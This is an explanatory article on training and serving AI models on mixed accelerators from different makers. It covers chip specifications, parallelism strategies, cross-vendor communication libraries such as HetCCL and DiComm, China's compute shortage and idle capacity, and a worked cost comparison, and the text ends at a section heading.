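# Combining different AI chips in one computing system, and what it changes in the competition for computing power

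## What it means to combine different chips in one AI system

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs as GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use), Google makes the TPU, and Huawei makes the Ascend. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of accelerators for months. Buyers usually choose one type from one maker and run that maker's software on all of them, which makes the system a uniform cluster.

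Combining different chips means giving up that uniformity, but people use the phrase for projects that have little in common. A company that trains one model on Nvidia chips and runs another on Google's has combined chips in a sense, and to do so it needs a second contract and some rewritten software. A laboratory that splits neighbouring layers of the same model between Nvidia and Huawei chips has to make the two kinds of chip exchange data, produce consistent numerical results and keep pace with each other.

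### The figures that describe a chip

Three figures describe an accelerator well enough for most purposes: arithmetic speed, memory (its capacity and its bandwidth) and link speed.

Arithmetic speed is measured in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second on fractional numbers. A PFLOPS is a thousand TFLOPS. The published figure is a peak that real work does not reach, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA's published totals for an installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs work out to about 50 PFLOPS per chip in a 4-bit format for inference and about 4 PFLOPS at 16 bits. Figures for two chips are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same format.

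The relevant memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is fast, scarce and packaged beside the accelerator chip. Its capacity in gigabytes limits how much of a model the chip can hold, and its bandwidth limits how quickly the chip can read that data.

Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it falls steeply with distance. *HetAuto* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of 300 to 600 gigabytes per second for NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips inside a server. It gives 100 to 400 gigabits per second for InfiniBand, a network between servers, and 10 to 100 gigabits per second for the lines between separate clusters (a gigabit is an eighth of a gigabyte). Link speed also differs a lot between makers. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists an Nvidia A100 server with eight chips and eight 200-gigabit network connections, and a server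 from an unnamed vendor in which sixteen chips share a single 100-gigabit connection. The Nvidia server therefore has 32 times as much network capacity per chip.

For some years buyers could ignore most of this, because a newer chip was better in every respect and by about the same factor. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 2.5 times the speed and 2.5 times the memory of its V100 (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026, *MemX*). Across chips from different makers, speed and memory don't rise together in this way. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on four unnamed types of chip and rated each against the A100. Chip A has 96 GB of memory, more than an A100, but only between half and all of its speed. Chip D has 32 GB and is one and a half to two times as fast as an A100. Chip B has 64 GB and is also slower than an A100, while chip C has 32 GB and less than half an A100's speed. Chip C is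 plainly the weakest, but whether A or D is better depends on the job.

The table sets A and D beside chips with names. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud, those for Rubin from NVIDIA's rounded totals, and the rest from Meng and colleagues and Tang and colleagues. (The text of *H2* at one point gives the 512 TFLOPS to chip C, but its table of specifications fits only D.)

| Chip | Peak speed at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | TFLOPS per GB |
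|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 125 | 32 | 3.9 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 | 3.9 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 12.4 |
| Nvidia H20 (96 GB version) | 148 | 96 | 1.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 4,000 | about 300 | about 13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 32 | 28.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 256 | 64 | 4.0 |
| Biren BR104P | about 300 | 32 | 9.4 |
| *H2*, chip A | 182 | 96 | 1.9 |
| *H2*, chip D | 512 | 32 | 16 |

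The last column, the ratio of computing speed to memory capacity, matters most for mixing chips. If two chips have the same ratio, they can share a model in proportion, because a chip that is twice as fast also has enough memory for twice as many layers. This doesn't work for a Biren BR104P and an Ascend 910B, because the faster chip has half the memory. Such a mismatch doesn't seem to depend only on the maker, although Meng and colleagues treat it as the distinguishing feature of mixing makers. In their own figures, Nvidia's H100 and H20 differ by a factor of eight, while Nvidia's A100 has almost the same ratio as the Ascend 910B, which comes from a different maker. Mismatches are generally becoming more widespread because computing power is growing faster than memory. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, estimate that computing power grew about 16-fold over five years and memory capacity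 less than 5-fold.

Some of the mismatch between chips is deliberate. Google's newest TPU comes in two versions, described in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The version for training models has 12.6 PFLOPS of computing power (at 4 bits), 216 GB of memory and 6.5 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The version for running finished models is slower, at 10.1 PFLOPS, but has 288 GB of memory and 8.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

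Peak speed also does not predict how much work a chip will do. Meng and colleagues measured two chips rated at about 300 and 256 TFLOPS, a ratio of 1.17. On a real training job, the faster chip did about 1.9 times as much work because the makers' software differed in how well it used the hardware. A shortage of memory can also make a chip with a higher rated speed the slower one. In Tang and colleagues' tests, chip D had the highest rated speed but trained more slowly than A or B.

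### Training, inference and the ways to divide them

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. In each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the model's layers and measure the error of its predictions. They then work backward through the layers to compute gradients, which give the direction to change each parameter, and adjust the parameters slightly. Inference means using the finished model. It has two phases: prefill, which reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, which writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every new token, decode rereads the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far. Prefill mostly needs arithmetic speed, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth.

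A large model does not fit on one chip during training. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters of the 100-billion-parameter model in *H2* alone take up 200 GB. Training also requires memory for the gradients, the intermediate results and the optimizer's data (running figures that help set how much each parameter changes). Engineers therefore divide the work among several chips, usually in three ways at once.

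Data parallelism divides each batch of examples among chips or groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model. At the end of the step, they all sum their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of a model across several chips, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. In a Transformer, the design behind most language models, they do this twice per block during the forward pass. This much communication is practical only over fast links, so the chips are usually in the same server.

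Pipeline parallelism divides the model into groups of layers, called stages, and each stage passes on only the results at its boundary. If the whole batch moved through four stages in one piece, three stages would be idle at any moment. Engineers therefore split the batch into micro-batches and feed them through in turn, so the first stage can start on the next micro-batch while the second works on the previous one. With four equal stages and eight micro-batches, a step takes eleven units of time and each stage is busy for eight of them.

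The number of chips used is the product of the pipeline, data and tensor parallelism. To train on 256 chips of type A, Tang and colleagues used 16 pipeline stages, 4 data-parallel copies of the model and 4-way tensor parallelism (16 × 4 × 4 = 256). Some systems add context parallelism, which splits long texts into pieces and gives the pieces to different chips.

### Why most software assumes identical chips

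Programmers usually write one program for a whole cluster, as if for a single chip, and mark how the system should split the data and the model. Every chip then runs that program on an equal share. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hetu v2* that this approach has symmetry built in, because the marks can express only even splits and the standard operations for exchanging data require every chip to take part in the same way. The alternative, a different program for each chip, can mean generating and managing thousands of programs in a large cluster.

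Splitting the work evenly is efficient only when the chips are equally fast, because a training step cannot end until the slowest chip finishes. If one stage of the earlier four-stage pipeline runs on chips half as fast as the rest, the step takes 19 units of time instead of 11, although the three fast stages still have only eight units of work each.

The best way to divide the work also differs between chips, so changing each chip's share is not enough. Qi and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on sixteen chips of one type at a time, trying every combination of settings. The A100s did best with no tensor parallelism, while the Ascend chips did best with 4-way tensor parallelism and micro-batches twice as large. Software that applies one setting to the whole cluster will therefore be wrong for some of the chips.

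The chips also differ in their software. Programmers wrote most AI software first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which does not run on other makers' chips. Chips exchange data through a collective communication library, software that lets many chips send one another data and sum it. Each maker writes its own library; Nvidia's is NCCL, AMD's is RCCL and Huawei's is HCCL. Wang and colleagues note that NCCL and RCCL can handle different generations of their own maker's chips, but not another maker's. The makers do have the network between servers in common. It supports RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without that machine's processor copying the data. Since accelerators normally come in complete servers of one type, different chips exchange data only across this network.

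Even a cluster of identical chips does not stay uniform for long, because hardware fails. Li and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 148 of them from faulty GPUs. Software that can handle unequal chips is therefore of some use even to people who never plan to combine different types.

### Four kinds of mixing, and which of them frees a buyer from one supplier

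"Heterogeneous computing" traditionally means pairing a general-purpose processor (CPU) with a coprocessor that handles a special task, such as graphics. Nearly every AI server is heterogeneous in that sense, because a CPU prepares the data and accelerators do the arithmetic. This pairing does not make the buyer any less dependent on the accelerator's maker. Four newer arrangements combine different accelerators.

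The simplest combination is a mixed fleet, in which one organisation owns or rents several types of accelerator but runs each job on a single type. Google Cloud, for example, offers its customers Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems alongside its own TPUs. In *Can OpenAI use Trainium chips if it agreed to use Nvidia chips?*, Peddie interprets OpenAI's talks with Amazon about Trainium chips as a wish to spread workloads over several suppliers. A mixed fleet reduces dependence on one supplier if the types come from different makers. When one maker raises its prices or delivers late, some jobs can move to another maker's chips, provided their software already runs on those chips. But because each job runs on a single type, a job that needs 10,000 accelerators cannot use 6,000 of one type and 4,000 of another.

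Combining the computing power of different chips to train one model requires a mixed run, a single training run spread over two or more accelerator types. The milder form uses several generations or grades of chip from one maker. Yu and colleagues combined three grades of Huawei's Ascend 910B and, in other tests, Nvidia's A100 with the RTX 3090, a consumer card. The maker's programming platform and communication library work on all the chips, which removes most of the difficulty but not all of it. The 910B2 is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3 and has the same memory, yet with existing planning software, on a model of 175 billion parameters, the slowest chips took up to 1.92 times as long to finish their share as the fastest. Mixing chips from one maker keeps old chips in use and eases a shortage of new ones. It does not reduce dependence on that maker and may increase it, since new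 chips from the same maker are the easiest to add.

Mixed runs are harder when the chips come from different makers. Tang and colleagues did such a run on 1,024 chips of four types, and Qi and colleagues did one on 736 chips, combining three Nvidia types with Huawei's Ascend. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system, on models of seven and eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The throughput ratio is a fairer test of a mixed run. It divides the run's output by the total output of its chip groups running separately, so a ratio below 1 means that the groups would have done more work apart. A comparison with an all-Nvidia system does not show whether they would.

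Only this arrangement allows a single large training job to use chips from more than one maker. The chips in each group still depend on their maker's libraries, and the run needs every group, so a failure in any one stops it. But the builder can reach the total number of chips it needs by buying whatever is on sale, and can change the proportions for the next run.

Mixed inference divides the steps of one model service between accelerator types, usually with prefill on one and decode on another. Huawei designs chips for this division. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, announced the Ascend 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training, which share the same computing die but have different memory. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR has 128 GB of memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, and the 950DT has 144 GB at 4 terabytes per second. This saves money because the prefill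 chip doesn't include fast memory that prefill would leave unused. A customer who combines these two chips still buys both from one supplier.

Inference can also be divided between chips from different makers. DriveNets, a networking company that sells equipment for such systems, points to research groups that have done it. The buyer's independence depends on whether either maker's chips could take over the other phase at a tolerable cost. If only one maker's chips can do the decoding fast enough, the service still depends on that maker, even with two suppliers.

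## Deciding whether to mix: scarce chips, idle chips and the alternatives

A uniform cluster is easier to build, program and repair than a mixture of chips, so an organisation needs a reason to mix them. Qi and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, give three reasons, based partly on their own experience. Data centres keep their old chips when they buy new generations, suppliers often cannot deliver a large number of identical high-end chips at once, and a mixture of cheaper and more expensive chips can cost less than a cluster of only the more expensive ones. The researchers add that a company's clusters usually serve many jobs at the same time, so even a large enough cluster is seldom free for a single job. The organisation then often cannot run the job at all without mixing chips, which makes a loss of efficiency easier to accept.

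### Why buyers cannot get enough identical chips

A high-end accelerator usually consists of one or more processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Advanced packaging joins them on a common base through thousands of very fine connections. The dies, the memory and the packaging need different production lines, each of which takes years to expand. The scarcest of the three limits the number of finished accelerators. If a chip factory doubles its output of dies but memory makers don't increase theirs, the extra dies go into storage.

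When orders exceed output, the supplier decides how many chips each customer receives, and when. A small or late customer may receive a big order in instalments, and the maker may already be selling the next generation by the time the last instalment arrives. Buyers can end up with two or three generations this way without ever planning to mix them. They have little reason to discard the older chips, because chips keep their value in a shortage. Guo (郭, 2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that some high-end cards have a market value of 70% of their original price after five years of depreciation.

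Renting chips does not avoid the problem. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025) lists nine types of Nvidia GPU on offer at Google Cloud, from the P4 to the B200. A customer who insists on identical chips may have to wait until enough of one type are free, even if the cloud has plenty of other chips free. Chen (2025), of the Chinese network operator China Mobile, calls the barrier between chips of different generations and makers inside a data centre a "resource wall".

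### How large the shortage is

Zhao (赵, 2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, reports that the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimate that supply covered 79% of worldwide demand for AI computing in 2024. They expect the share to fall to 71% in 2027 and to recover only to 77% by 2030. The value of the unmet demand would grow from $38.9 billion in 2024 to $380.9 billion in 2030, which implies that total demand grows about ninefold. IDC and Inspur say that the makers of chips, memory and servers cannot expand as fast as demand, and that energy is also short. Inspur sells servers, so it has an interest in such forecasts. Demand is also hard to measure when nobody has yet had to pay for it.

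In China, where US export controls restrict purchases of the best foreign chips, the gap seems to be widening faster. *拿下近半市场，中国AI新云的国产异构之路* (Shuzhi Qianxian 数智前线, 2026) cites figures from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. In the first quarter of 2026, demand for AI computing was 417% higher than a year earlier, while supply was 128% higher. Domestic factories cannot close the gap soon. *全国500座智算中心* (Saige Dadao 赛格大道, 2026) puts the capacity of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at about 2.6 million AI chips a year and demand for domestic AI chips at more than 4.2 million.

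The shortage has already affected users. Lü (吕, 2026) reports in *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”* that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi service on 19 July 2026, because requests for its new model were approaching the limit of its cluster. Building more computing centres would not have relieved the shortage quickly, since one normally takes two to three years to build in China. Guo gives nine months as the record, for a centre made of prefabricated modules.

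Some published figures for the shortage do not measure unmet demand. Guo compares China's capacity at the end of June 2026, 2,185 EFLOPS (an EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS), with an estimated demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for the year, and concludes that about 17% is missing. But the second figure comes from a report by IDC and Inspur, where it is a forecast of China's capacity in 2026, not demand. China had already passed that forecast by the end of September, when the ministry counted 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year before, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026).

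### Why China has idle chips at the same time

Despite the shortage, Chinese computing centres report that most of their capacity goes unused. The usual evidence is a count of card-hours (one accelerator card available for one hour). Shuzhi Qianxian reports, without naming a source, that about 3.8 billion card-hours were supplied in 2025 and about 1.4 billion, or 36.8%, were used. Two earlier articles, Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (虎嗅网, 2026) and the one by Saige Dadao, credit the same numbers to CAICT, but neither names a CAICT publication.

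These numbers cannot describe all of China's chips. A card that is available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 cards. IDC, which Shuzhi Qianxian also cites, counts about four million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 alone. The CAICT figure therefore probably covers the capacity that centres offer for rent and leaves out most of the chips that large technology companies run for themselves. That would fit Saige Dadao's report that Alibaba's chief executive told investors hardly a card in its cloud servers is idle. A card-hour also counts the same whether the card is weak or strong, so 36.8% is a share of time and a poor guide to the share of computing power.

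Other figures for idleness measure different things. Huxiu quotes a manager at Tencent Cloud who puts the average use of GPUs in Chinese centres at below 30%. He multiplies the chips' speed, 0.6 of what they should reach, by their load, 0.5 of what they could take. Only the load measures idleness in the ordinary sense, and better software might recover much of the lost speed. Li Wenyao (李, 2026) reports in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地* that 71.4% of the rack space in Chinese data centres holds equipment. All of these percentages can be true, because a full rack may hold a card that nobody has rented, and a rented card may be waiting for data.

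The idle capacity is concentrated in certain brands and places. Guo writes that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips run at full load and have presold their new capacity, while most centres with chips from smaller makers are idle. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing power but, by market estimates, only 11% of the demand. A signal from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too long for services that must respond immediately.

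Many centres are also too small for the work where chips are scarcest. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (中国信通院, 2025) estimates that training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards. Centres of around a hundred PFLOPS are enough to adapt smaller models or run finished ones. The report finds the weakest results at centres built by local governments or state-owned companies. Saige Dadao attributes this to the targets of local officials, who are accountable for the amount invested and the number of racks, while the companies that might rent the chips care about the cost of running a model.

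Mixing could put some of this capacity to use, especially where several groups of chips are each too small for a job. It would do little for a centre that has no customers or a slow connection. It also would not remove the work of adapting models to each chip, which keeps buyers away from the smaller makers. According to Shuzhi Qianxian, there are more than ten kinds of Chinese accelerator and dozens of popular models, which makes hundreds of combinations, and tuning one thoroughly can take several dozen people. One unnamed centre used less than 20% of its pool of different Chinese chips over a year, partly because customers had to adapt their models to each chip. A mixed run needs the same work first, because a chip that can't run a model's layers efficiently on its own won't run them efficiently beside an Nvidia chip.

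### The choices, from the easiest to the hardest

**Waiting for identical chips** takes no new engineering, because the software already works and the engineers know how the chips fail. The new chips may also be better than those on sale today. Waiting makes sense when the delivery date is near and reliable, but it is a poor choice for a buyer far down the supplier's list, since the date may slip and competitors keep training models in the meantime.

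**Keeping each job on one type of chip**, as in a mixed fleet, requires engineers to port and tune the software for every type, but different types never have to exchange data within a job. A fault in one group also doesn't affect jobs on the others. Ordinary cloud software can already manage such a fleet. CAICT's *云计算产业发展研究报告* (中国信通院, 2026) reports that Huawei's Cloud Stack handles Ascend and Nvidia chips in one pool, and that Chinese operators now commonly run several types side by side. This is usually enough for an organisation with many small and medium jobs, which can give its newest chips to the largest training run and use the rest for inference, experiments and adapting small models. However, no job can use more chips than the largest single-type group contains.

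**Dividing inference** makes different chips work on the same request, but they interact only when the prefill chip sends the KV cache to the decode chip. If a prefill machine fails, the operator can send the request to another. The Chinese AI company SenseTime uses domestic chips for prefill and keeps its scarce high-end GPUs for decode. It told Shuzhi Qianxian that it estimates each high-end chip might then produce two to three times as many tokens. The method helps only with inference, but it is attractive mainly because inference has become the larger part of the work. Guo estimates that training accounts for only a quarter of China's AI computing.

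**Dividing a training run** is the hardest way to mix chips, because they must exchange data in each of many thousands of steps, and a slow or failed group holds up all the others. The case for it is that a model may need more chips than any one group contains, when the organisation cannot wait. Moving smaller jobs elsewhere no longer helps then, because even an empty group would be too small.

The choices are ordered by engineering effort, which suggests trying the easier ones first. An organisation with idle chips and a queue of small jobs gains more, and sooner, from a mixed fleet than from a mixed run.

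### Waiting or mixing: a worked example

Suppose a training run would take 100 days on an organisation's existing chips. The organisation also has access to slower chips that would add 40% to its computing power. It expects a throughput ratio of 0.9, meaning the mixed system would do 90% of the work the two groups could do separately. The mixed system would then have 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26 times the output of the original chips, and the run would take 100 / 1.26, or about 79 days. The organisation could instead wait 60 days for a new cluster twice as powerful as its present one. The run would then take 50 days and end on day 110, 10 days later than if it had started immediately on the original chips alone.

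Mixing saves about 21 days in this example. That gain disappears if the engineers need at least that many extra days to make the chips work together and the run cannot begin until they finish. In general, if the run would take *D* days on the chips in hand, the mixed run ends after *E* + *D* / ((1 + *a*) × *r*) days, where *E* is the number of days of engineering, *a* is the extra computing power (here 0.4) and *r* is the throughput ratio.

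The comparison changes if the present chips start training instead of sitting idle until the new cluster is ready. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run, and they can load it on another cluster and continue the run there. By day 60 the present chips have done 60% of the work, and the new cluster does the remaining 40% in 20 days. The run ends on day 80, at almost the same time as the mixed run. Starting early also reduces the time lost to engineering a mixed system. If the slower chips join on day 20, the original chips will already have done a fifth of the work.

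| Plan | Calculation | Run ends on day |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the chips in hand | 100 | 100 |
| Stand still for 60 days, then use the new cluster | 60 + 100 / 2 | 110 |
| Start now, move to the new cluster on day 60 | 60 + 40 / 2 | 80 |
| Mix from the first day | 100 / 1.26 | 79 |
| Stand still for 20 days of engineering, then mix | 20 + 100 / 1.26 | 99 |
| Start now, add the slower chips on day 20 | 20 + 80 / 1.26 | 83 |

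If the new cluster arrives on time, mixing is hardly any faster than starting now and moving to the new cluster later, and it takes far more engineering. But mixing does not depend on the delivery. If the new cluster comes 30 days late, the run that starts now and moves ends on day 95, while the mixed run still ends on day 79. Starting now and moving is probably the better choice for a buyer who trusts the supplier's date, but a buyer who has seen such dates slip has a stronger case for mixing.

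The result also depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 0.9. Below 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71, the mixed run is slower than the original chips alone. Such losses occur, especially when the chips are in separate clusters. In a test that Qi and colleagues cite as a reason for building their system, a training step took 9.47 seconds within one cluster, 14.86 seconds across two and 29.72 seconds across four. The slowdown from one cluster to two corresponds to a ratio of about 0.64.

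Mixing is also more worthwhile for longer runs, because the engineering takes about as long for a short run as for a long one. At the same ratio, mixing saves 6 days on a 30-day run and 62 days on a 300-day run. An organisation that will train several models on the same mixture can spread the engineering over all of them, so it may accept a first run that saves no time.

Finally, the slower chips may be more useful elsewhere. They add 40% to the computing power on paper but only 26% to the output of the run, about two thirds of what they could do alone. If the organisation has other work for them, such as inference for its customers, it gets more from its chips in total by keeping them apart. Mixing them would save 21 days on the run, but the slower chips couldn't do that other work in the meantime. If they would otherwise sit idle, as many in China do, mixing them takes little more than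 electricity and engineers' time.

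## Making chips from different makers exchange data and compute alike

Before engineers can train a model on chips from different makers, they have to build a path for data between chips whose makers' libraries do not work together. They also have to make sure that the chips' arithmetic agrees closely enough for the model to learn what it would have learned on one type of chip alone.

### Why one maker's library cannot send to another's chips

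Training relies on a few standard operations for exchanging data. Send/receive passes data from one chip to another. AllGather collects a piece of data from every chip in a group and gives each chip the full set. AllReduce adds up the numbers from every chip and gives each chip the sum, which is how data-parallel copies of a model combine their gradients.

Nvidia's NCCL library and AMD's RCCL implement these operations as kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator itself. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes the operations fast but ties them to one maker. NCCL's kernels use CUDA, and RCCL's use ROCm, AMD's equivalent.

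Shared source code would not be enough, because the kernels also depend on small details of the hardware. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta, which trains models on both Nvidia and AMD chips. One fast protocol writes data in 128-byte units, each including a flag that signals to the receiver that the data has arrived. AMD's chips handle memory in 64-byte lines, so they split each unit in two. Meta's engineers switched to 64-byte packets, with 56 bytes for data and 8 for the flag, and AllGather became twice as fast. If an Nvidia chip sent 128-byte units to an AMD chip set up for the smaller packets, the receiver would check for flags in the middle of the data.

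PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write their models, hides these differences behind one set of commands, which it passes to whichever library is installed. But all the chips in a group must use the same library.

### Copying through the host processor

The simplest way to move data between chips from different makers is through the host, the server's ordinary processor with its own memory. Any maker's accelerator can copy data to and from its host. The sending chip copies its data into host memory, the host sends it over the network to the other server's host, and that host copies it into the receiving chip. Gloo, an open-source communication library, works this way.

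The extra copies are slow because they cross PCIe, the connection between an accelerator and its host. Wang and colleagues found that, for a 2 GB transfer between an Nvidia chip and another maker's, copying the data out of one chip and into the other took more than 3.8 times as long as two copies inside the chips' own memory. PyTorch's version of Gloo also sends the data by TCP, the standard internet protocol, which uses the host's processor throughout the transfer.

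Only data passing between different makers' chips has to be copied through the host's memory. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* describes a system that used Gloo to send results between pipeline stages on different makers' chips, and NCCL and RCCL for everything else. Each GPU also had its own network card. This setup was faster than using Gloo for everything, but still much slower than avoiding the host's memory. Copying through the host is probably most useful at the start of a project, when engineers want to check whether a mixed run trains correctly.

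### Direct transfer between device memories

The faster remedy is to use RDMA on the accelerators' own memory. It works across makers because network cards share a standard programming interface, called verbs, and accelerators do not. DiComm, the communication library that Tang and colleagues wrote for *H2*, proceeds as follows:

1. Each chip registers part of its memory with the RDMA driver, which allows the network card to use it.
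2. The two servers open a connection and exchange the addresses and access keys of the registered memory.
3. The sender's network card reads the data from the chip and sends it over the network.
4. The receiver's network card writes the data into the other chip's memory.

The host processors set up the connection, but the data never enters their memory. The accelerator's maker still has to cooperate a little, because its driver must give a network card access to the chip's memory.

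Direct transfer cut DiComm's latency (the time a message takes to arrive) by an average factor of 9.94 compared with TCP through the host. The factor ranged from 1.79 to 16, depending on message size.

Transfer speed also depended on which network card each chip used. A server usually has several cards, and each chip has a shorter path to some of them than to others. Tang and colleagues had eight chips send 64 MB messages at the same time. From chip A to chip B, each reached 5.51 gigabytes per second through a distant card and 9.56 through a near one. From B to D, the speeds were 5.23 and 9.91. A builder can therefore nearly double the speed without new hardware by assigning each chip a near card.

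HetCCL, the library of Wang and colleagues, also keeps the data out of host memory, but it adds a copy inside each chip. A program on the host has the sending chip copy its data into a buffer that the network card can already read, then has the card send it. A similar program on the receiving side copies the data to its destination. The buffer holds 64 MB in pieces of 4 MB, so one piece can travel while the chip copies the next. Because the host controls the transfers, they take longer to start than with the chip makers' own libraries, at 0.10 to 0.40 milliseconds compared with 0.05 to 0.18, though Gloo needed 1.73 milliseconds.

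HetCCL's bandwidth advantage over Gloo is less certain, because the paper reports 17 to 19 times in its abstract but more than 6 times in its evaluation. The gain was much smaller in training, where computation takes most of the time. Compared with copying through the host, HetCCL shortened a training step by 9.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 16.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

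### Adding up numbers across makers

AllReduce is harder than sending data because a chip also has to add the values. Writing an addition kernel for every type of chip takes a lot of work, and some makers don't give outsiders the tools to write one. HetCCL instead uses the addition function already in each maker's library.

Suppose Nvidia chips N1 and N2 and Huawei chips H1 and H2 have to add up their gradients. Each maker's library first adds the gradients within its own pair, leaving the sums for the first half of the model on N1 and H1 and those for the second half on N2 and H2. H1 then sends its sums to N2, which has free space for the first half. Both sets of first-half sums are now on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's library can add them. The same happens with the second half, and each maker's library then distributes the results within its own group. The method needs at least two chips from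 each maker. If a maker has only one chip, HetCCL does the addition on the host.

This detour slows communication a lot. In tests with pairs of makers, AllGather reached 85.7% to 97.8% of the bandwidth of the slower maker's own library, while AllReduce reached 70.8% at best. Wang and colleagues also ran HetCCL on 32 Nvidia GPUs, treating them as two separate groups. AllGather kept 97.4% of the bandwidth that NCCL reached on the same chips, and AllReduce only 59.1%. Since all the chips in that test were identical, most of AllReduce's loss must come from the method of adding, not from differences between makers.

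A builder therefore has good reason to sum values only across chips from the same maker. Tang and colleagues do this, and chips from different makers in their system exchange data only when one pipeline stage passes its results to the next. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* takes the same approach.

### How much data crosses between makers

In the 100-billion-parameter model in *H2*, each token is a list of 8,192 numbers when it passes from one layer to the next. With 4,096 tokens in a micro-batch and 2 bytes per number, a message between two stages is 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 67 MB. Sending it takes roughly 7 milliseconds at 9.56 gigabytes per second and 12 milliseconds at 5.51.

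The transfers take little time compared with the computing between them. On 256 chips of type A, Tang and colleagues measured 136.9 tokens per chip per second with four copies of the model, so each copy finished a micro-batch about every 0.47 seconds. In that time, one message crosses the boundary forward and another of the same size comes back with gradients. Together they take about 14 milliseconds with the near network card and 24 with the distant one, which is 3% or 5% of the 0.47 seconds. The chips can also work on other micro-batches while the messages travel.

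This explains why the slow route delayed training less than its latency suggests. On 1,408 chips of types A and B, replacing direct transfer with TCP through the host made a training step only 10.1% longer. An earlier system, *HETHUB* (2024), trained Llama 2 models on 768 accelerators, linking AMD chips to another type over Ethernet at only 25 gigabits per second. A 67 MB message would take about 21 milliseconds at that speed.

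Tang and colleagues also made the messages smaller. Under tensor parallelism, each chip sends only part of the result through its own network card, and the receiving server reassembles the parts over its fast internal links. Without this, a step took 4.8% longer.

The alternative would be to give each maker's chips complete copies of the model and sum the gradients across makers. This model's gradients take up as much space as its parameters, about 200 GB before they are divided among the chips. That is some 3,000 times the size of one message, but a training step sends many messages and sums the gradients only once. With a batch of 2 million tokens, the messages across one boundary total about 33 GB in each direction, while the gradients would need about 200 GB in each direction, even after each maker's group had summed its own. With a batch of 8 million tokens, the messages total 131 GB,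 which narrows the gap.

A stronger reason for passing messages between stages is that they are sent throughout the training step, while most of the gradients are ready only near its end. Another is that the messages don't have to be summed across different makers' chips, the operation HetCCL performs worst.

### Common interfaces for different chips

Moving data between chips is of little use if a model's program runs on only one of them. A PyTorch program is a sequence of operators, such as multiplying two matrices or taking an average, and each chip maker supplies its own versions. The makers don't all support quite the same operators, and operators with the same name may behave differently.

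Tang and colleagues put a common layer, DiTorch, between PyTorch and the chips. One part, DIPU, gives all chips the same commands for managing memory and starting work. Another, DIOPI, defines what each of more than 300 operators must do, and each maker's library has to supply versions that meet those definitions. A researcher can run an existing program on any of the four chips by adding one line to it. HetCCL also plugs into PyTorch, as a communication back end, so programs can use it without changes.

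Another approach is to translate the program. AMD's tools convert CUDA code into HIP, a similar language for its own chips. At Meta, AI agents do much of the remaining work by compiling the translated code, reading the error messages and making corrections until it builds. The translated code can still be slow. Nvidia's chips execute threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 can leave part of an AMD chip idle. Zhang and colleagues increased training speed by up to 1.5 times over the directly translated version, partly by adjusting the models to the AMD chip's larger memory.

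vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, supports many chips through plug-ins that the makers or volunteers maintain. In *How to run a model use heterogeneous GPUs*, an undated thread on vLLM's forum, a user asked how to run a model on two Nvidia cards and two from the Chinese maker Hygon. The reply, which reads as if a machine wrote it, was that one running copy of vLLM can use only one type of chip, so the user should run a separate copy on each type. Separate copies are enough for a mixed fleet, but mixed inference also needs a program to carry the KV cache from one copy to the other.

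Chipmakers now often prepare this software before a model comes out. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release, 17 November 2026. Each chip still needed tuning of its operators, memory use and parallelism. Support on the first day is therefore a reason to try a chip, but little evidence of how well the model will run on it.

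### Why the same multiplication gives different results

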